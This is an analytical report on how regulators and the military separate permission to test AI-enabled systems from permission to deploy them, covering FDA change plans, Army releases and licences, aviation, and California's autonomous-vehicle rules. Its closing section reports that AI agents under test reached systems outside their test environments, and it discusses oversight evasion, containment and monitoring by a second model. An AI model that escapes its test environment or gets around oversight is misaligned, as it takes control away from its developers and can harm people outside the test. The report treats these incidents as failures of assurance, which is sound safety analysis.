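A program that retrains its software every month can't easily go back to a senior board each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer normally needs a new marketing submission to make a significant change to a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission as long as it follows the plan. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022.

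The current guidance for AI-enabled devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is not binding, and it calls for the same three parts that the FDA's 2024 edition set out in detail:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
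- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from more hospitals and makes of scanner. Each new version must find at least 94 per cent of collapsed lungs overall and at least 90 per cent on every make. The company then considers three changes.

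| Proposed change | Test result | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on images from six more hospitals | 95% overall, at least 91% on every make | Release it under the plan |
| Retraining for a new make of scanner | 96% overall, but 87% on an older make | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| Adding the detection of lung tumours | Outside the plan | Make a new submission |

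The 2024 edition recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Otherwise, the software might do well because it has learned the habits of one hospital's radiographers. In its account of the guidance, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) adds that the test data should be sequestered, so that the developers have no access to them.

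The FDA approves a way of producing and testing new versions before those versions exist. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that a single checkpoint, the saved state of a model after training, doesn't describe the next version. The approved tests therefore have to be able to catch a bad version, because no FDA reviewer will look at it before release.

The changes that plans can cover, as listed in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), are compatibility with new equipment, retraining or a new model architecture, and slight adaptations of the intended use. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), retraining to restore lost performance has different benefits and risks from retraining for a specialised task, even if the technique and the kind of data are the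 same.

Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change control plan, the law requires the manufacturer to compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. This rule would be useful well outside medicine, because small losses can add up without a fixed point of comparison. If the truck's camera software started at 99.5 per cent detection and each update could be 0.2 points worse than the last, ten updates could bring it down to 97.5 per cent. Comparing every update with version 5.0 would prevent this.

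Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods, or underlying model. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August asking for comments on how to regulate them. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which resembles the continuing decision that Richard and colleagues describe. The paper sets no policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

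Richard and colleagues list plans of this kind as an option for agentic military systems, and one could also work for the truck. The truck's plan might allow monthly retraining for the same terrain and speeds if each new version misses fewer than 1 per cent of people in every condition and does no worse than version 5.0 on any critical case. It would exclude higher speeds, new terrain, and any change that affects the radar brake or the cut-off.

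Fresh test data would be expensive. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 approaches without a miss, so four conditions would need about 1,200 new approaches for every update. Unlike a hospital, the Army also faces an enemy who may look for weaknesses in each new version, so a red team would have to attack each version before release. If that takes three weeks, monthly retraining may be too frequent, even if the developers can do it quickly.

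## Permissions between testing and general deployment

Soldiers often receive an AI-enabled system before the Army can certify it for general use. A brigade may need supply drones this year, while gathering evidence about every climate and task could take three more years. The permissions for this period allow more than a single test but less than general use. Some limit the system's tasks and conditions, while others limit which units may have it or for how long.

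### Licences that widen with the evidence

Tate and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the military license autonomous systems in stages. Each license would specify missions, environments and a concept of operations (how people plan to use the system). For each property that matters, the program would write a dependability case, an assurance case that may concern security or reliability as well as safety. An authority would grant the license once these cases gave it enough confidence in the system for the specified missions.

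The main example is the wind-sensitive reconnaissance drone, which plans its own route to a target. Its first licence would cover light winds over flat ground. The next would add either stronger winds or ground with tall obstacles, and only the last would allow both at once.

The last step needs its own tests, because two conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the drone strays up to 1 metre from its planned path in a light wind and up to 6 metres in a strong one, and that path passes 4 metres from any buildings. The drone will miss the buildings in a light wind, and a 6-metre error doesn't matter over flat ground. But in a town in a strong wind, it could hit a wall even though it had passed every test for the earlier licences.

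Someone also has to check whether the wind exceeds the licence's limit. The drone can't do this reliably without a wind sensor, because it usually has to calculate the wind from its own speed estimates, which high winds make less accurate. A gauge at the launch site is more reliable but can't measure gusts between buildings 2 kilometres away. The licence should therefore include a margin for error and a rule for getting the drone home if the wind rises during a flight.

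Licences could also limit how much the drone does by itself. The authority might allow flight under close remote control first and independent flight much later. Tate and colleagues expect success in the easier mode to add confidence in the harder one. Remote-controlled flights would add confidence in the motors and the radio, but they would add confidence in the route-planning software only if it was running and the team recorded what it would have done.

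Testers would score the drone's behaviour using what Tate and colleagues call normative oracles. Each oracle has a standard of good behaviour, a way to compare the drone's behaviour with it, and a score. Testers don't need to specify the best route in advance, because it is much easier to recognise afterwards that a drone got stuck. They would first run the drone's real software in a simulated environment and then fly real drones, using the same oracles for both.

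Engineers could build some oracles into the drone as run-time monitors, but each built-in oracle needs a new check. On the Boeing 787, developers put a test for misaligned packets of transponder data into the routine that handled the packets. They set no standard for the new routine and didn't monitor it during testing, so they never learned how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

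Fielding could start as soon as the licensed part of the system was useful. Units might receive a surveillance drone designed for all weathers, day and night, while it was licensed only for daytime imaging in fair weather and low wind. Its flights under that licence would then support a wider one. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, but the program also has to keep testing the system on a range in conditions the licence does not cover, or it cannot safely widen the licence.

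Every design change would require the authority to license the changed drone, possibly with different limits. If a drone kept learning in service, the authority would also re-license it at intervals or after particular events. If the drone's new behaviour justified only a narrower licence, a unit might reset it to its original state. The program could recall the drone if a monitor found that its decisions were drifting from the standard.

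The 2016 paper is a proposal and doesn't report a trial on a real drone. Tate and colleagues found little practical guidance on combining licences for separate modules into a single licence for the whole system. They also concluded that the testing methods of the time could not support fielding systems that learn.

### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense described a similar method, task-based certification, in its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. Testers assess whether a system can perform the tasks its mission requires, instead of passing or failing it on each requirement. They divide each task into subtasks, create realistic scenarios with threats and unexpected events, and measure accuracy, speed and safety. The authority certifies the system only for the tasks it performs well enough, and adds more as the system matures.

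For the cargo truck, "deliver supplies to a platoon" might include following a road, stopping for people and reversing to an unloading point. If the truck does only the first two well, a soldier can take over to reverse it.

Both methods are modelled on how people gain qualifications, and both permit limited use early. A commander may find task certificates easier to use, because orders assign tasks and seldom specify conditions such as wind speed. The licensure proposal requires a written argument for each claim, while the guidebook treats assurance cases as a separate method. A program following the guidebook could therefore certify that the truck stops for people after testing it only with people who were standing. A licence that had to list its conditions would make it easier to notice that other postures had not been tested.

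The guidebook lets certification standards change as technology and test methods improve. This is sensible while testers are still learning, but a certificate for "stopping for people" might mean something different in 2028 than in 2026. Each certificate should state the standard and test scenarios it was based on. The department acknowledges that good scenarios take a long time to develop and that some scoring will be subjective.

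To decide when to add a task, a program might use another method from the guidebook, a model that plots failures over time and predicts when performance will be good enough. Most such models don't account for changes in the environment, so the program can't use them to predict from a steadily improving daytime record when the truck will be ready to drive at night.

### Conditional, urgent and training releases

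Materiel release has also had limited forms. The U.S. Army's *AR 700–142* (2013), a regulation that the Army has since replaced, defined three besides full release:

- A conditional release was for a system that did not yet meet every requirement. The program manager wrote a "get-well plan" that listed each unmet condition, a workaround, the expected date of the fix, the office that had imposed the condition and the state of funding. The command receiving the system had to accept the plan, and the program had three years to close every condition.
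- An urgent release let the Army field a system quickly to fill a gap. The system had to meet minimum safety requirements and minimal performance goals, and the Army had to be able to support it, though not necessarily in the way it preferred.
- A training release let Army schools use equipment to write courses and train soldiers. The equipment could be a prototype or lack major parts, but the trainers had to accept its limitations.

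Suppose the truck's camera software still misses soldiers lying down at night. A conditional release might ban night driving near where soldiers sleep until the developer fixes the problem. The get-well plan makes the fault visible and gives someone a deadline for fixing it. This works well for a known fault with a dependable workaround, but less well for learned software whose other faults nobody has found. The fix is also harder to schedule than the repair of a cracked bracket, because retraining may not work the first time and may introduce a new fault.

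An urgent need can justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't make the truck any better at detecting people. The release should therefore state the need and the estimated risk, so that someone can reconsider the decision when the need has passed.

The Army changed the whole process in July 2026. According to *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026), programs used to start with a long checklist and try to remove what did not apply. They now assess their urgency, scale, intended lifespan and complexity, then select relevant requirements from a library. They also agree early with the safety, test and support offices on the evidence each decision needs.

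This could help AI-enabled systems, since a program can select evidence about training data that the old file did not include, but it could hurt them if nobody on the program knows to ask for that evidence.

The Army first tried the approach in a six-month pilot that involved 26 programs and included a control group. One program, for small launched drones, delivered more than eight months sooner. McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, writes that the new process preserves the assurance soldiers depend on, but gives no accident or failure figures. A six-month pilot is much better at measuring time saved on paperwork than at detecting a rise in rare accidents.

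The authority to approve a release has moved too. Under the 2013 regulation, the command that would maintain the equipment approved most releases. If ATEC objected and that command could not resolve the objection, it went to the head of Army Materiel Command. Now the decision is made by a portfolio acquisition executive, who is also responsible for delivering the system. McCallum argues that this gives one person both authority and accountability. The executive can weigh safety against schedule with full knowledge of both, but also has a strong reason to keep to the schedule. McCallum doesn't say who would settle an objection from ATEC, or whether conditional and urgent releases remain separate categories.

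### Prototypes lent to units

The Army also sends systems to operational units partly to find out whether they are useful. The U.S. Army's *Army Awards Initial Delivery of Joint Tactical Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems* describes the "initial fielding" of an autonomous supply aircraft that units will experiment with and assess. Fielding usually follows assessment, but here they happen together. The unit needs the protection of a test and some evidence that the aircraft can operate without a test team.

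Each limited permission takes some premises from the argument for a safety release and others from the argument for certification.

| Permission | From the release argument | From the certification argument | What could make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or task certificate | Narrow conditions and a known software version | The AI works within those conditions, and the tests represent them | The system leaves the conditions and nobody notices |
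| Conditional release | Workarounds protect people from the known faults | All the other premises, for every copy issued | Soldiers stop following a workaround, or an unknown fault appears |
| Urgent release | An authority accepts extra risk for a stated purpose | The system meets minimum safety requirements without range staff | The urgent need ends but the system stays in use |
| Training release | The people and places are known, and the trainers accept the limitations | Students can supervise the system | Soldiers train on a version that behaves differently from the fielded one |
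| Loan of a prototype | The hazards, operating limits and software version are known | Ordinary soldiers can supervise it during their own training | The exercise grows beyond the limits |

A mixed argument like this can be sound, but only if each premise is true in the new setting. Suppose a safety release relies on an engineer who watches one truck and holds its cut-off. A company borrows the truck and gives the cut-off to a soldier who is driving the vehicle behind. On paper, both arguments seem to support the loan. But the soldier is too busy for the cut-off to be a dependable safeguard for people in front of the truck, and nobody has shown that the camera software is good enough to protect them without it.

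### The Army's less restrictive safety releases

In December 2025, Sumpter described how ATEC had loosened its safety releases to keep up with loans and experiments of this kind. Of the more than 50 releases the Evaluation Center wrote around the time of its three experimentation events, more than 34 were for small drones, their payloads and counter-drone equipment. The other 19 were for systems such as ground vehicles, communications and soldiers' equipment. Several of the changes remove a limit that used to support one of a release's premises.

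| Change | Premise affected | What ATEC offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| An extended expiry date, or none | The equipment is still the test article described | The release holds only while hardware and software stay the same, and ATEC can amend it quickly |
| Releases addressed to a higher command | The people exposed are few, known and trained | Illustrated training aids, still in development in December 2025 |
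| Group releases for small drones | The team has identified this drone's hazards | A list of common risks and precautions, for unarmed commercial drones on an approved list |
| Signature at the lowest level | Someone with enough authority has reviewed the risk | A faster decision, with no substitute check that Sumpter mentions |
| Some releases waived | All of them | Sumpter doesn't specify |
| Risk shown with and without safeguards | Safeguards keep the harm within a known limit | More information for the commander, who can choose which risks to accept |

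An expiry date limits exposure to software updates and also prompts a new review of the system, which may find worn brakes or new soldiers who never had the training. The no-changes condition doesn't prompt that review, and it works only if the unit learns of every update. An open-ended release would be safer with a scheduled inspection and a check of the software version before each event.

Group releases are easiest to defend for very light drones, which can do only limited harm whatever their software does. But the releases cover drones in the Pentagon's Groups 1 and 2, which include aircraft weighing up to about 25 kilograms. A 1-kilogram drone flying at 15 metres per second has about 110 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²). A 25-kilogram drone at 30 metres per second has about 11,000 joules, a hundred times as much, so the same precautions would not suit both.

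Letting a lower-level official sign the release probably does little harm for simple equipment, since a senior officer with more than 50 releases to sign could hardly study each one. It matters more for a new AI-enabled system, because a junior official may find it harder to delay an exercise that a general wants to hold. Waivers also matter more for new systems. For equipment with familiar hazards, a waiver avoids a document that would contain nothing new, but for the truck it would remove the document that specifies how far away soldiers should stand.

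Showing the risk with and without safeguards gives commanders a real choice, but the evidence for one figure may be much weaker than for the other. Suppose the truck's cut-off fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the AI. Even if the AI failed on every approach, the truck would hit someone on at most 0.1 per cent of approaches. Without the cut-off, the risk depends entirely on the AI, and the evidence might only place its failure rate between 0.1 and 10 per cent, a hundredfold range. ATEC should show that range instead of a single rating. A commander who drops the cut-off because a single rating looks tolerable is relying on evidence about the AI that a release was not meant to require.

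### The dispute over speed

The Army's changes are part of a wider Department of War push to adopt AI faster. The department's AI strategy of 9 January asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend, though the strategy doesn't define it. The department also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release.

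The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists certification, along with test and evaluation, among the areas where "blockers" may need removing. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, calls such barriers "operational risks" in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The Navy announced its own strategy in July 2026 in *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy adopted the same ranking of risks. It also planned an "AI War Council" that would approve some wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. The council and many other measures were due by the end of December 2026.

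The best argument for speed is that people also die because of delay. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save ten soldiers a year but its faults would kill one a year, and another year of testing would halve the deaths from faults. Waiting that year would mean nine more deaths overall. The safer gun would then prevent one death every two years, so it would take 18 years to make up for the delay. Use in the field can also reveal problems that no test range would, and the strategy calls for feedback from operators within days.

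This calculation depends on the estimate that the gun's faults will kill one person a year. If the true figure is 20, fielding the gun kills ten more people each year than it saves. Testing is the main way to find out which figure is right before the gun is fielded. The strategy gives no figures for either kind of risk, and a single ranking can't be right for a gun, a supply truck and a program that drafts letters. The case for speed is much stronger when the department removes delays from contained tests than when it shortens the evaluation of a system that soldiers can't get away from.

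Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, made the broader case against lower thresholds nine months before the strategy appeared. They argue that engineers cannot show a system is safe enough until society has decided how much risk it will tolerate. The United States made that decision for nuclear power even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. For AI, Khlaaf and Myers West say, companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over the decision and used a supposed race with China to justify more risk. They see little evidence that the systems perform well enough to give the promised advantage, and argue that unreliable ones could weaken the country that adopts them.

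They also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The truck, for example, could hit fewer people than human drivers do and still be unacceptable if it hits nearly everyone who is asleep on the ground.

The strategy changes no numerical threshold. MIL-STD-882E still applies, and it has always let an authority accept a serious risk for a good reason. A defender of the strategy could add that the Pentagon, unlike an AI company, answers to elected officials. But much of the objection remains even with the thresholds unchanged. If officials accept a risk as Medium because nobody did the tests that would have shown it to be High, they tolerate more danger than before without having decided to.

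*Feature Comment: Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal critique, objects in particular to the waiver board and argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The board cannot waive requirements set by law. But safety releases and materiel releases come from Army regulations, and the senior reviews of autonomous weapons come from a departmental directive, so the board may be able to waive most of the approvals between a prototype and its users. Each waiver should at least record which premise it leaves without evidence and what will protect people instead.

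According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon needed to remove barriers but now lacks the people and facilities to evaluate what it adopts. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. In Army evaluations from 2024, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, and human analysts 84 per cent. Nobody outside the program can tell whether the gap has closed. The Pentagon also missed its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

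Supporters of speed will find this criticism hard to dismiss, because it is consistent with their goal. Soldiers avoid systems they don't trust, so delivering a model within 30 days saves no time if they then don't use it. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, but according to War on the Rocks it provided no money for either and named no office to lead assurance.

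Some members of Congress want to put more of the reviews into law, where the board could not waive them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill called for AI governance frameworks and teams to assess models. In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a more specific bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would require one review before a covered system enters prototyping or formal development and another before fielding. The second review would check that someone was monitoring for changes in the system's data, environment and use. Each approval would last three years.

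The bill would bring back an expiry date of the kind ATEC has been removing, though for different approvals. One gap is that an approval would extend to any "substantially similar variant", and a retrained model might appear to qualify even if it had become worse at recognising people. Like the current directive, the bill requires new testing after later changes, which would catch some of these cases. It also exempts unarmed platforms, so the cargo truck would need neither review.

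## The same division in aviation, road vehicles, medicine and general-purpose AI

Civil regulators also separate permission to test from permission to deploy. Like the Army, they need evidence that can come only from live use, but many of the tests they oversee can't take place on a closed range. Each field therefore has its own way of protecting people during tests.

### Experimental and type certificates

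In the United States, a company can fly a new aircraft before anyone has approved its design if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an experimental airworthiness certificate. For a research aircraft, federal rules require the company to describe the purpose of the experiment, the number of flights or length of time it needs, and the area where the aircraft will fly. The company doesn't have to show that the aircraft meets the design standards for carrying passengers.

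Operating limitations protect the public instead. Typically:

- The aircraft stays in an assigned area until the company has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics.
- It avoids densely populated areas and busy airways unless the FAA specifically allows them.
- It carries no passengers or cargo for payment.
- The pilot tells anyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

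These limits work like those in a safety release, and the people most exposed are a test crew who know what they are flying.

A type certificate is the FAA's finding that a design meets the airworthiness standards for its category and has no unsafe features. A production certificate covers the factory's ability to build aircraft that match the design, and each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The production and airworthiness certificates link the aircraft that passengers board to the approved design, and configuration audits do the same for the Army's trucks.

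Airline passengers know nothing about the aircraft's design, and it flies over cities, so FAA guidance for large airliners puts the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion per flight hour. By the formula used for the drone, showing this through flight alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft, so most of the assurance has to come from analysing the design and controlling how engineers develop it.

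Flights under an experimental certificate can still help get a design approved. The FAA issues these certificates partly to let companies show that a design complies with the standards. The results count only if the aircraft flown matches the design the company submits.

### Standards for learned components in aircraft

Existing aviation software rules require developers to connect each function to a documented requirement and then to a test, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. This process fails for learned software because nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters.

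It also undermines a standard check on whether testing was thorough. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent structural coverage of a neural network. Suppose a hand-written program brakes only if an obstacle is within 30 metres. Testers need at least two cases to run both branches, so a coverage report can show that they missed one. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph of an empty runway can give full coverage even if the network has never been tested on an image of an obstacle.

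A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on this problem since 2019. It is writing one standard under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, which would cover data, training, verification and the installation of a trained model in an aircraft. The committee's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a target date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December. Supporting guidance and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

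The first edition will also leave out the most safety-critical functions. Aviation assigns software a level from A to D by how much harm its failure could do, with A for failures that could destroy the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has agreed on guidance only for levels C and D, where a failure would, for example, add to the crew's workload. Known error rates help to explain this caution. Adler and Klaes (2022) estimated in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that models for common classification tasks misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases. The strictest level in general industrial safety standards allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Models have improved since 2022, but aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is far stricter than the industrial one.

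The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules, and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

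EASA (2026), in a conference paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, said that an authority should ask an applicant, among other things, whether the test evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and whether the expected human role is realistic in them. The agency warned that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It would ask for less evidence about an AI tool used in, for example, design work if someone fully and independently verified the tool's output. The same reasoning allows an independent safeguard to reduce what a program must prove about the AI.

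The FAA has started with individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out, with little risk to a flight, what evidence a learned component needs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the two agreed on a method for showing compliance, and the usual assurance requirements were not relaxed for the network even though it was a small part of a larger system.

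The same paper describes the FAA's concern that the joint standard deals mainly with the development process and too little with the finished model. The agency wants measurements of the model itself, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside its intended conditions. Both kinds of evidence are useful because a careful process can still produce a model that misses something, as the truck program found with soldiers lying down at night, and measurements of a finished model depend on carefully collected and labelled data.

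Permission to test an AI-controlled aircraft is currently much easier to get than certification to deploy one. A company could put a neural network in control of an experimental aircraft over empty desert, with a test pilot ready to disconnect it, but it would have no agreed standard for certifying the same network to control an airliner.

### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that they cover heavy-duty vehicles as well as cars. A manufacturer goes through three stages, described by Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*:

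1. The manufacturer tests the vehicle with a safety driver, who can take over.
2. It tests the vehicle without a driver.
3. It applies to deploy the vehicle on public roads.

Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light-duty vehicles and 500,000 for heavy-duty ones. The rules also call for safety cases, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

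Mileage alone can't show that a vehicle is safe. If a car completes the required 50,000 driverless miles without injuring anyone, we can be 95 per cent confident that its injury rate is below one per 16,700 miles, but a rate close to that limit would still be terrible. Kalra and Paddock's figure for showing that a vehicle matches the human death rate is about 275 million miles without a death, which is 5,500 times the required distance. The required miles give the manufacturer a minimum of experience with the vehicle, but most of the reasons for believing that it will be safe in use have to come from the safety case.

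Some requirements apply to both testing and deployment. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, staff who remotely drive or assist a deployed vehicle must meet the requirements in the testing rules. Evidence also comes from vehicles in service. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Manufacturers must also write instructions and support training for emergency crews, who may have to move a vehicle with nobody in it.

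### Why public roads provide little containment

In the truck's first test, eight trained soldiers stood 50 metres from a fenced course. A self-driving car in its first public test may pass within 2 metres of a cyclist who doesn't know a test is under way. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by choosing quiet streets, good weather and low speeds, but it can't clear the streets or train the people on them. The public test therefore lacks two premises of the argument for a safety release, that the harm the vehicle can do has a known limit and that only a small, trained group is exposed to it.

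In the first stage, the safety driver has to make up for both, which is why Koopman and Osyk wanted evidence that the driver stays alert and can respond in time. The second stage removes the driver. A remote assistant may help a car that is stuck, but may not have time to stop one that is about to hit someone. The manufacturer then needs good evidence about the driving software even before it has permission to deploy, so the argument changes most between the first and second permits. Deployment brings more vehicles, more years of operation and the general public as customers.

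Independent safeguards are also harder to design for road vehicles. Adler and Klaes explain that simple protections, such as limiting a robot's speed or stopping it in an emergency, often make it less useful because they apply regardless of the situation. On a road they can also be dangerous. A car limited to 15 km/h would be a hazard on a motorway, and so would one that stopped in its lane whenever its software's confidence was low.

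A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed that pulling over, usually a sensible backup manoeuvre, can cause harm. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment later that month.

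### Investigational devices and informed consent

In the US, an investigational device exemption lets a company test an unproven medical device on people in a clinical study to find out whether it is safe and effective. An institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects the participants, must approve the study. If the study poses a significant risk, the FDA must approve it too.

The FDA can refuse a study if it has reason to believe that the risks outweigh the expected benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge gained. It can also refuse if the arrangements for informed consent are inadequate. Participants must be told about the foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and they can leave at any time. The company may not claim that the device is safe or effective while it is still studying whether it is. A similar rule for safety releases would have stopped the misleading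 briefing slide about the truck.

Suppose a company has trained software to set the doses of an insulin pump. It can test the software on simulated patients and put a separate limit on the dose, but a simulation can't reproduce everything that affects a real person's blood sugar. At some point the company has to test the pump on a person. A test range protects people by keeping them away from the machine, so it can't be used for this test.

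The possible benefit to the patient helps justify the risk. Suppose 8 in 100 patients on ordinary treatment have a dangerous episode of low blood sugar each year. Early evidence suggests that the new pump would reduce this to 5, but that software errors would cause 1 more. A patient might reasonably prefer a total risk of 6 in 100 to one of 8. The soldier standing near the truck bears the added risk without any comparable benefit.

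The study is needed because these figures are uncertain. If software errors actually cause 4 episodes in 100, the total is 9, and the pump is worse than ordinary treatment. Patients' consent makes it fairer to expose them to this risk but doesn't reduce it. The company therefore starts with a few patients under close observation, and the study plan should specify when to stop.

Consent also has limits that matter for other fields. A patient whose blood sugar drops while driving may injure someone who never agreed to take part in the study, so an early study might forbid driving. Pedestrians near a self-driving car haven't consented either. A soldier under orders isn't free to leave as a patient is, so the Army can't justify extra risk just because the soldiers knew about it.

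To sell a device, the company has to support a broader conclusion. For the riskiest devices, the FDA grants premarket approval if there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Its probable health benefits have to outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed, and the evidence usually includes clinical trials. A trial may have involved 200 carefully chosen patients with nurses nearby, but buyers will include people who skip meals or misread the display.

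Many AI-enabled devices receive clearance, which is based on substantial equivalence to an existing device. Some never need a study that puts patients at risk. A company whose software marks collapsed lungs could test it on thousands of stored X-rays without affecting anyone's treatment. Such tests contain the risk well but don't show whether busy doctors will trust a wrong mark, so the manufacturer needs separate evidence about how doctors use the software. Later versions need either new submissions or a predetermined change control plan.

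### Training and releasing a general-purpose model

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, usually decide for themselves whether to train a model and whether to release it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it. It defines deployment as releasing the system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By this definition, a company that uses a model to work on its own software has already deployed it, even if no customer can use it.

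A developer can easily move an AI model from testing into use without a formal decision. A model that answers exam questions on an isolated computer can do little damage, but the same model can do much more if engineers let it edit the developer's code. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

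In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues, which would add a decision point well before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. A case for further training would need to make the narrower claim that the company can continue to train and test the model at acceptable risk even if the model behaves badly. This is much like the claim in a safety release. The evidence would concern isolation, access to other systems, monitoring and the ability to stop a run.

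The premise that a safety case describes the model being tested is especially hard to satisfy during training, because the model changes continuously. A case written at the start of a month can't describe the exact model that will exist at the end of it. The company could set points at which training pauses for tests, and give the model no new tools or access until it passes. The company would also need someone with the authority to stop training, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date.

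A claim that a test environment will contain an AI system also needs evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Richard and colleagues describe the incidents as failures in the companies' evaluation programs and a sign that testing practice is still largely ad hoc.

An AI company can have a separate team check the isolation of its test computers before it runs a model on them, just as a range engineer checks the truck's cut-off. The team can repeat the check whenever the setup changes. A second AI model that monitors the first may help, but if the two had the same training, they may have the same faults.

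The number of tests also matters. The truck's release covers a single morning, while a company may run a model hundreds of thousands of times. If containment fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs, 200,000 runs would produce about 20 failures. These failures might affect people who knew nothing about the test. An argument that relies on containment therefore has to cover the whole test program, including the possibility that one fault in the setup affects every run.

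Release needs a different conclusion, because the model is no longer isolated and the company can't list everything users will ask it to do. Some users will try to misuse it. The company needs evidence about the model's dangerous abilities and about how well its safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. It can begin with a small group of users and withdraw access if something goes wrong. But if it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), it can't recall the copies others have downloaded, so the evidence has to be good enough before publication.

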